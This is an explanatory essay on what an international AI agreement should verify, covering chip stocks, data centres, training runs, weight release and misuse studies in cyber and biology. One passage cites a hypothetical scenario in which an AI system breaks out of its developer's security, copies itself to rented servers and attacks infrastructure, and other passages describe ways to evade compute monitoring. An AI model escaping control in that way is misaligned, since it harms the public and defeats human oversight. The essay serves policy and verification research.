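# What an International AI Agreement Should Verify: Misuse, Loss of Control and Racing

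## The stages of AI development and what outsiders can see of them

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states accept limits on how they, or the companies on their territory, build and use AI systems. Verification lets each side find out whether the others are keeping to the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by a panel of independent scientists, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another party is doing. The brief deals with "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

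Rival states need verification because restraint can hurt a state that practises it alone. If a state holds back its own companies while its rival does not, it will fall behind, and a careless developer could still release a model that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can trust others to do the same. They already see a version of this in domestic politics, where American and Chinese lawmakers both appear to have backed away from stricter rules for fear of losing ground. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a good method gives a reliable warning before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage.

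Proposals for an international AI agreement have three aims. The first is to prevent misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The second is to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The third is to limit racing, in which states or companies speed up development and take more risk for fear of falling behind. Whichever aim the parties choose, their inspectors have the same development pipeline to examine: chip production, installed chips, data centres, training runs, weights, deployment and use.

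### Chips and the buildings that hold them

The pipeline starts in semiconductor factories. AI chips are processors that carry out vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. These factories need specialised lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output by counting its machines or measuring its floor space.

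Some AI chips are several times as fast as others, so analysts use two units instead of a simple chip count. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which can perform about two million billion FLOPs a second in the low-precision number format now common in AI. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. That example comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. The method needs no access to any factory, and most of its estimates carry a 90% interval that spans roughly a factor of two. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the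 chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Sold chips add to the compute stock, which is all the AI chips that a state or company owns or can use, weighted by performance. The world total had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install chips, so perhaps 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world stock at that date, by Epoch AI's count.

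The location of the chips is harder to establish. Customs records give a first estimate. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But the records have gaps where people have a reason to hide shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which is consistent with large-scale smuggling around American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of China's. An outsider can therefore know the global total fairly well and still be badly wrong about a single country.

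Most of this hardware sits in data centres, and large ones are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, builders now take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

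In satellite photographs, an AI data centre can be distinguished from a warehouse by the cooling units on its roof or around its walls, its rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts count the fans on the cooling units, work out how much heat the units can remove, and infer how much power the chips use. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which covers a Chinese campus, analysts judged that one building had started operating partly from the coloured blur of moving fans on its cooling towers and partly from the cars parked in front. By August 2026 they estimated that the campus had 170 megawatts of power capacity and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips.

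These power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's data-centre database is weaker on coverage. In early December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and many sites below 100 megawatts go unnoticed. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds for the same reason.

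### Training runs and weights

Developers use some of these chips to train models. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which software feeds the model an enormous amount of text, has it predict each next word or fragment, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test. Each attempt receives a score, and the training software strengthens whatever led to high scores. Running a model is called inference. Training also involves a lot of inference, because the model must produce huge numbers of attempts during reinforcement learning.

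The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some proposed agreements set a threshold in FLOP above which a run needs permission or must be reported.

At its theoretical peak of 1.6×10^20 operations a second, the Horinger campus could perform as many operations as the Grok 4 training run in about 36 days. Chips run well below their peak in practice, so a few months would be more realistic, assuming that all the buildings could work on one job. A remote observer could not tell from the fans whether the chips had spent those months training a model or answering customers' questions.

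The developer knows which of the two is happening, and a cloud company that rents out the chips may know too. Anyone else must rely on indirect signs. Large training runs need very fast connections between groups of chips, and MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, describes in its *Summary* how verifiers could use this. They would get temporary access to sample workloads, learn which patterns of power draw and network traffic go with harmless work, and then watch for those patterns from outside. MIRI concedes that a determined cheat could probably defeat such methods, especially as developers get better at spreading one training run across many small sites.

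A training run produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk; a much larger one would need a few disks. Copying the file gives off no heat that a satellite could detect. MIRI also knows of no defence that would stop a determined attacker with the weights from overriding the behaviour that the developer trained into the model.

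A verifier who has the file is also still far from knowing what the model can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are still inadequate. The alternative is to test the model's abilities. When the verifier and the developer are rivals, the verifier also has to be sure that the model being tested is the one the developer actually uses.

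### Deployment and use

Deployment means running a model, either for outside users or inside the company that built it. Copies of the weights run on many chips, often in the same kind of building that houses training. OpenAI, for instance, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used the same chips for research, training and inference. Anyone can see a public launch, but internal deployment can happen without leaving a public trace, and the contracts that determine which AI company uses which data centre are often secret. Wasil and colleagues limited their catalogue to unauthorised training runs and data centres, and left detecting unauthorised deployment to later work.

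The last stage, use, consists of requests and the model's responses, or long chains of both when a model works as an agent. A single chatbot query takes less energy than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, according to Epoch AI, so no one could identify a harmful query from a power meter outside the building. The company that runs the model can read its own logs, but if someone runs a private copy of the weights, there may be no logs for anyone else to read.

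### Observability and capability relevance

Two properties of each stage matter when drafting an agreement. Observability is how reliably another party can find out what is happening at that stage, with or without the host's cooperation. Capability relevance is how much that party can learn from this about the danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

The usual claim is that the stages of AI development become harder to observe, but more relevant, as one moves from chips towards use. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot see a weights file, which fits on a few disks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's reasons for building verification around computing power support the first half of the claim. Frontier models need computing power, large amounts of it are detectable, and inspectors can measure it. Few actors control it, and a state can keep it from others, which is hardly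 possible with data or algorithms that anyone can copy.

Evidence about chips is less relevant because so many of them are used for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest was used to select advertisements and posts for social media feeds. At the other end of the pipeline, a log of someone asking a model for help with a pathogen is very close to the harm itself.

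The claim works as a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. A smuggled chip is harder to find than a set of weights that a company has published for anyone to download. A larger difficulty is that relevance depends on the danger in question. Suppose a state knows only that a rival's Horinger campus holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre by computing power. If the worry is racing, the figure is useful because it bears directly on how fast the rival can move. If the worry is loss of control, the state can use it to estimate the largest training run the campus could host in a given time, but not to tell whether anyone is running one or how the resulting model behaves. The figure is almost no help in assessing misuse, because that danger depends on who can reach a capable model and what they ask of it. Any scoring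 of the stages therefore has to start from the aim. Baker and colleagues make a related point about rules, which is that even if a state proved beyond doubt that a rival's model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, someone would still have to show that this number has anything to do with the risk.

### Remote observation, inspection and built-in devices

Wasil and colleagues compiled an early catalogue of ten verification methods and sorted them by how much cooperation each one needs. Five need no cooperation from the state under suspicion. These methods, which arms-control specialists call national technical means, are satellite and infrared images, monitoring of energy use, customs data, financial intelligence, and information from whistleblowers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check states' reports about their nuclear activities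 and to plan its visits. Remote methods work well for detecting large physical objects but poorly for detecting what software is running. A state could also hinder them by building a data centre underground or inside a power plant, or by pumping its waste heat into a large body of water.

Inspection with access means visits to chip factories, data centres and AI developers. At a data centre, inspectors could compare the identifiers on the chips with a declared inventory, look for tampering and examine any activity logs the chips keep. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year to count specific hardware. Such visits need little new technology, but they require the consent of the state under suspicion, which may fear exposing its secrets, and they work best at sites that inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues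 therefore separate checking that declared uses of computing power are what the owner claims from checking that no undeclared uses exist.

Devices built into or attached to hardware could do part of this work continuously and reveal less. A chip might confirm its rough location by exchanging signals with several servers, since the delay limits how far away it can be, or it might report when its owner connects it to more chips than the rules allow. The closest precedent that Wasil and colleagues found is a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Separate power meters and network taps could do a similar job for chips that lack such functions. None of this is ready for use between hostile states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates vary widely, with some experts expecting production at scale within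 two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and others thinking it impossible. Even if the optimists are right, millions of chips already in service lack such mechanisms, and the parties would have to retrofit them or wait for their owners to retire them.

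## How to work out which stage matters for a given aim

An agreement can prevent a harm only by interrupting a step that leads to it. Choosing a verification object (the thing inspectors count, measure or examine) therefore means starting from the harm and working backwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already plans nuclear inspections this way. According to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*, staff first analyse the plausible paths by which a state could acquire material for a nuclear weapon, then set technical objectives for the steps along those paths, and finally choose inspection measures.

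### From the harm back to the stage

The drafters of an AI agreement would begin by writing down one specific harm and the chain of events that leads to it. "Misuse" is too broad to trace, so a better starting point would be a small group releasing a pathogen it designed with help from an AI model. That chain runs from a company training a capable model, through a public launch or a theft of the weights, to the group's questions to the model and its laboratory work. Racing produces quite different chains. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a race could end in war. The cost of keeping up may grow until a state would rather fight than go on paying, or a state may attack because it expects its rival to become much stronger.

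The drafters would then mark the last point at which someone can still stop the harm. If the pathogen group uses a company's own service, the company can refuse the request at any time before the model answers. If the company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the last chance within AI development comes before publication. For loss of control, the last chance may come even earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI system breaks out of its developer's security, copies itself to many rented servers and kills hundreds of people by attacking critical infrastructure. Governments in the scenario delete every copy. If they could not, the last chance would have been before the breakout, and rules on how customers use the model would have come too late.

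The third step is to ask which stages every such chain must pass through. All of them need chips, but that doesn't make chips the right object for every aim, because a chain can pass through a stage without breaking any rule there. The pathogen group needs very few chips, and a ceiling on a country's total stock would not stop it from using them. A stage's importance therefore depends on how many of the chains would have to break the drafters' proposed rule there.

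Finally, they would ask whether anyone would notice a breach early enough to stop the harm. Suppose inspectors visit a site every six months and the harm becomes unstoppable three months after the breach begins. A visit falls within those three months only half the time. If governments need a month to respond, the visit has to fall within the first two months, and the chance of that is one in three.

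Digital records raise the same problem. Harack and colleagues point out that four steps may happen at different times: a state applies a rule, hands over a sealed record of what it did, lets others check the record, and faces penalties for any breach. The inspected state often prefers a long delay before the check because it helps protect its secrets, while the other side wants a short one. A long delay could make warnings come too late, even if the records are excellent.

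### A simple scoring model

A simple model combines these questions. Let c be the share of harmful paths that require breaking a given rule, weighted by how likely each path is. Let d be the chance that inspectors detect such a breach in time. The value of the rule is c × d, the chance that enforcing it alone would expose a harmful path in time. The numbers in the following example are assumptions.

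| Rule | d | Misuse (c × d) | Loss of control (c × d) | Racing (c × d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the compute stock | 0.8 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Limit on training runs | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Rule on deployment | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The values of d follow the rule of thumb that chips are easier to observe than training, and training is easier to observe than deployment. The values of c reflect the different chains. Someone who misuses AI rarely needs a forbidden quantity of chips, but often needs a company to offer a model without the required safeguards. Most paths to loss of control begin with a new, more capable model, so they tend to involve a forbidden training run. A state that wants to win a race usually tries to get more computing power than its rival.

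With these numbers, the best single rule against misuse is on deployment (0.15), the best against loss of control is on training (0.35) and the best against racing is on the compute stock (0.56). The deployment rule would give timely warning on only 15% of misuse paths, so an agreement aimed at misuse would need several rules, or help from outside AI policy. The values of c for misuse add up to 0.75, so at least a quarter of the misuse paths break none of the three rules. For loss of control and racing they add up to more than 1, because one path can break several rules.

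Some of these rankings are fragile. If d for the training rule falls from 0.5 to below about 0.34, the ceiling on the stock becomes the better choice against loss of control. At 0.3, for example, the training rule scores 0.21 and the ceiling 0.24. Such a fall is plausible because a state could hide a training run by splitting it up. Scher and Thiergart consider a run needing 100,000 H100 chips, split among 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal it. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it. The choice for racing is much less sensitive to d, since the stock ceiling's value would have to fall from 0.8 to below 0.29 before the training rule overtook it.

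The values of c can also change. As more dangerous abilities fit into small models, fewer harmful paths have to break a limit on training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of chip-based controls, cites evidence that models well below such limits can still pose serious risks. It concludes that regulators would have to keep adjusting the limits and eventually add tests of what models can do.

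Real values for d would be hard to obtain, even with long experience. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how likely they are to miss a diversion of material from a declared facility, and can get that chance down to 10% when they use all their measures. They have no accepted method for secret facilities. Listner, Canty and colleagues propose four in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. The simplest assumes that inspectors would also miss 10% of secret facilities if they used every tool they had, which they admit is almost impossible to validate. Another counts past successes and failures, but there are few known cases of cheating. It therefore makes sense to try a wide range of values in the c × d model and check whether the same stage consistently ranks first.

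### Where the model goes wrong

The most serious flaw is that c × d is an average, while a cheating state can choose its path. Baker and colleagues reason that a state trying to hide a violation will choose the path where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. In the example, the limit on training runs scores 0.35 against loss of control, but 30% of the paths do not break it. A state that knows this can take one of those paths with no risk of being caught by the training inspectors.

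Listner and colleagues describe a fuller model that allows for this choice. Analysts list every technically plausible path to a weapon and grade each step for difficulty, time and cost. They multiply the chances of escaping detection at each step to get the chance of completing the path undetected. The state then compares its options. Leaving false alarms aside, its expected payoff from a path is the gain from success times the chance of escaping detection, minus the penalty times the chance of getting caught.

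Applied to AI, with the values of d from the table, a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2, the calculation looks like this:

- A state that runs a forbidden training run on a forbidden stock of chips escapes both checks with a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its expected payoff is 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7.
- A state that uses permitted chips for the forbidden run escapes with a chance of 0.5, for a payoff of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
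- A state that stays within both limits and improves its algorithms instead faces no check, and its payoff is 1.

The state gains 0 by complying, so it would work on its algorithms. More inspectors at chip factories would not change this. An agreement could still cope with such a path if the path were so slow or difficult that the state gained little from it. This is why Listner and colleagues grade the paths for attractiveness as well as risk of detection.

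The average is still useful for harms that nobody plans. A careless company that loses control of an AI system did not choose its path to evade inspectors, so it makes sense to ask what share of the likely paths a rule covers. But loss of control could also follow from a deliberate secret project, and in that case the weakest check matters more than the average.

Another problem is that the table gives each rule a single value of d, although the time available to respond depends on the harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries and gives a formula for this dependence. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month about a continuing breach, and the other country has w months in which a response would still help, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Monitoring that has a 0.8 chance of exposing a breach within twelve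 months therefore has only about a 0.24 chance of exposing it in time if the harm arrives after two months. The time available to respond is closely related to breakout time, the time a party needs to reach the forbidden outcome once it starts to cheat.

How high the chance of detection, d, needs to be also depends on the aim. In Gan's illustration, a country receives a payoff of 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once d reaches about 32%. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

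Deterrence at the lower level may be enough against racing, where governments weigh gains and losses in roughly this way. It is less reassuring against loss of control, because a developer who wrongly believes a system is safe will underestimate the risk of going ahead, and one failure could be irreversible. States have accepted very different levels of certainty in the past. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to a chemical weapons convention only after the verification problem was solved, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

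The model also scores each stage separately, although a rule on one changes the others. Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if an agreement limits only computing power, progress will continue through better algorithms and data. Scher cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every computing cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need bigger tests to advance the frontier, and these are easier to detect. A limit on chips would slow this research without stopping it, and would cover fewer of the ways to develop dangerous AI as algorithms improved.

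Rules can also support each other. Inspectors must know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing, so a chip inventory may belong in an agreement against misuse even though it scores only 0.04 by itself. Harack and colleagues add that strict control over creating a model could prevent people from copying its weights. Fewer organisations could then deploy the model, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch, which would raise d for the deployment rule.

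Separate checks can also leave gaps between them. A state might do half of a forbidden job in a declared data centre and half in a hidden one, with each half too small to count as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount the agreement forbids.

### How the main verification reports choose their goals

Few studies of AI verification start from a single harm. Most use goals selected to allow a survey of the available methods. This is reasonable for research, but it can mislead a negotiator who treats the list of goals as a list of priorities.

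Scher and Thiergart examine three goals, which are locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. They chose these because earlier research had discussed them and verification methods could plausibly address them. They say other goals may matter more, and their example of a better one is that all frontier development should follow a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause one, that safeguards would contain it, that it would behave well even if it were able to cause one, or that other trustworthy AI systems judge it to be safe.

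Scher and Thiergart judged the science of AI safety too immature to build the analysis on such arguments, so they used pretraining compute as a stand-in. In March 2026, MIRI, where both worked, still called training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for a model's abilities. Pretraining compute suits loss of control better than misuse, and it becomes less suitable as developers do more of their training after pretraining. Scher and Thiergart foresaw that future agreements might have to cover those later stages and inference too.

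An appendix to Scher and Thiergart's report outlines how inspectors might check a safety case directly. An international body would first approve the developer's plan. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the developer had followed the plan. They would also keep the weights in a few secure data centres, where they could check that the promised safeguards were running. Such an agreement would have to withstand governments willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make violations at least a hundred times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

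Baker and colleagues cover only AI development and deployment that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, partly because a much lower limit would require intrusive checks on consumer hardware. They split each of their two checks into two tasks. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that the description is truthful and that the work follows the rules. For undeclared computing, they must rule out secret work in declared data centres and large hidden data centres.

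This division makes it easier to see what a new device would add. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record data entering and leaving a group of chips. The gateway would help show whether declarations about known data centres were true and complete, but the design does not address hidden ones. If hidden data centres are the weakest point of an agreement, the gateway would do little to raise the overall chance of detection.

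The size limit suits racing and the largest training runs. It suits misuse less well because, as Baker and colleagues concede, a frontier model might be dangerous even when someone runs only a few copies. They also doubt that any agreement could keep a given level of capability out of reach forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. For them, the purpose of verification is to watch the most advanced systems closely enough that people can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

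Harack and colleagues take the broadest view. They analyse agreements to share knowledge, share resources such as chips, pool resources for a common project, prepare for AI emergencies, and regulate development and deployment. To keep their conclusions from depending on good luck, they make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency.
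- Algorithms may improve rapidly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

In the c × d model, the first assumption lowers d for rules on training, and the second lowers c for any limit set in chips or FLOP. Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

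Harack and colleagues also favour rules on the early stages, such as chips and the creation of models. They argue that states can reach more stable agreements over the sources of power than over its use, for example over coal and steel rather than tanks. Such agreements also make sense when nobody yet knows how powerful AI will become. This argument is good when the aim is to limit a race but weaker when the aim is to prevent misuse, for a reason they identify themselves. A security expert testing a company's defences and a criminal planning to break in may send a model exactly the same request. No rule on how developers create the model can separate the two, because the difference lies in who is asking and why.

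## Preventing misuse: checking access, release and use

The company that runs a model is often the only party that can find out who is using it and why, so an agreement against misuse has to start with deployment and use. The people who do the harm, such as criminal gangs, are usually not parties to the agreement and would not admit inspectors. But states can promise that companies under their authority will keep dangerous models away from these people, and inspectors can check the companies.

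### The models that attackers use

Attackers do not need the most advanced AI models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the rise largely to hacking frameworks, which let a model run attack tools by itself and learn from its failures. Attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. Developers originally wrote the frameworks to help organisations test their own defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

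AI-assisted hacks are rising across sectors, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin's account does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so the warning shows that attackers use both routes but not which matters more.

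*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such abilities reach people without training. In an earlier study at RAND, a research institute, novices and technically skilled users had eight hours to work on hacking challenges with the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which a model runs commands on a computer, using two models available to the public in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators put no real knowledge of hacking into their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

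The later study used newer models and had them do the work themselves instead of advising a person. The challenges also had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. Even so, the novices' challenges did not require Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed at the time under restricted access.

### Four ways to reach a capable model

Some attackers will use a company's own service if its safeguards are weak. The company runs the model on its own chips and receives every request, so it can refuse requests, suspend accounts or fix a weakness for all users at once. An agreement could include checks that the company has tested the model, that the safeguards are running and that it reports serious incidents.

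Others go through a reseller, who opens accounts and sells access to strangers. The company's filters still apply, but the company no longer knows who its real customers are, and a buyer who loses one account can move to the next. An agreement could require companies to confirm the identity of large customers and to look for accounts whose traffic resembles that of many unrelated people. Inspectors could also try to buy anonymous access to a restricted model on an illegal market. If they succeed, they have evidence of a failure without having to enter a data centre.

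A thief who copies the weights escapes all of these controls. Inspectors can examine the company's security beforehand, and that security is also central to preventing loss of control. After a theft, they have little left to inspect. States could still promise to tell each other promptly when a dangerous model is stolen, so that hospitals, power companies and software makers can strengthen their defences. The promise would not cover thefts that the company never notices.

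Finally, a company may publish the weights itself, and anyone can then do what a thief could do with stolen weights. This is the only route in which a known organisation makes a deliberate decision before the attacker gets anything.

### Release as the point of no return

Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot enforce access rules or keep usage records for copies it does not control. It also cannot suspend users of those copies or repair weaknesses in them.

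A model can also become more dangerous after release, because new tools make it more useful. The frameworks in the NCSC's warning do this for cheap open models. If a new framework makes a hosted model dangerous, the company can test the combination and restrict access. Nobody can restrict access to a published model file, so a test before release has to leave a margin for tools that do not exist yet. Testers should at least train the model further on dangerous tasks and connect it to the best available agent software.

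Release is also unusually easy to observe. A company that wants people to use its model has to tell them where to find it, so inspectors can download the same file as everybody else. They don't need to worry that the developer has shown them a different model, or that their tests will expose the weights. A request typed into a private copy is closer to the harm, but no outsider can see it. Release offers the best compromise between relevance and observability because it determines whether any later control can work and it happens in public.

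Outsiders see a release only when it is too late to stop the harm. In the scoring model, d stood for the chance of detecting a breach in time to stop the harm. If the breach is publishing a file, d is close to zero even though everyone may detect it within hours. Penalties could deter a well-known company with assets to lose, but not an employee who leaks the file anonymously.

The agreement should therefore make the duty apply before release. For example, it could require a developer to give inspectors 60 days' notice and let them test the exact file it intends to publish. The inspectors would record the file's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Once the model passed, the developer could publish only a file with that hash. Anyone could then check the published file's hash against the recorded one, and a release without a registered hash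 would be an obvious breach.

The parties would also have to agree on which results should block a release. OpenAI's safety rules, for example, define a "Critical" level for cyber abilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

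A recent British test suggests how inspectors might measure this. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical.

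The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A security team might have stopped it, since the NCSC finds that today's attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. The institute also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public service. But testing without safeguards is right for a decision about releasing weights, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards too.

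A ban on releasing models at the Critical level would not have stopped the attacks that the NCSC describes, which used cheap models against familiar weaknesses. A ban with a much lower threshold might have covered those models, but they are already public and no state can recall them, so a release rule can only limit further increases in danger.

### The case for open models

Open models have benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a foreign company. Independent researchers can study them, and security teams can use them to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does. Sperisen and colleagues warn that testing only a model's ability to attack misses this help to defenders. A release ban would also strengthen the few companies that sell hosted access, and states whose companies compete by publishing weights may refuse to sign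 an agreement that includes one.

Defenders of open release can also argue that a model's risk depends on how much it adds to what attackers already have. If a search engine is nearly as useful, withholding the model achieves little. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, had no instructors, and had to find their own methods and materials.

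To complete the core sequence, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

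This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it cannot show that anyone in either group could have made a dangerous virus alone.

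The results also apply only to the models of mid-2025. RAND's first cyber study found no significant benefit from chatbots of that period, but by April 2026 agents were solving its challenges by themselves. Results in biology may change more slowly because someone still has to handle the cells, although Hong and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to models connected to automated laboratory tools. A test result used to justify a release should therefore have an expiry date. If the developer has not released the model by then, inspectors should test it again with current tools.

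How long a release should wait depends on the harm the model could cause. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, s the chance that further testing would reveal the danger, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if p × s × H is greater than B. If p is 2% and s is 50%, H must be more than 100 times B. The harm from an epidemic could easily be that large, but the harm from a modest increase in fraud probably would not be. This favours a narrow rule that delays a model only if tests show it is clearly better than public models at helping people cause mass harm. Most open models could then be released without delay.

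### What inspectors can verify about a hosted model

If a company keeps its weights private, inspectors can't use the easiest check, which is to download the file. They need another way to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

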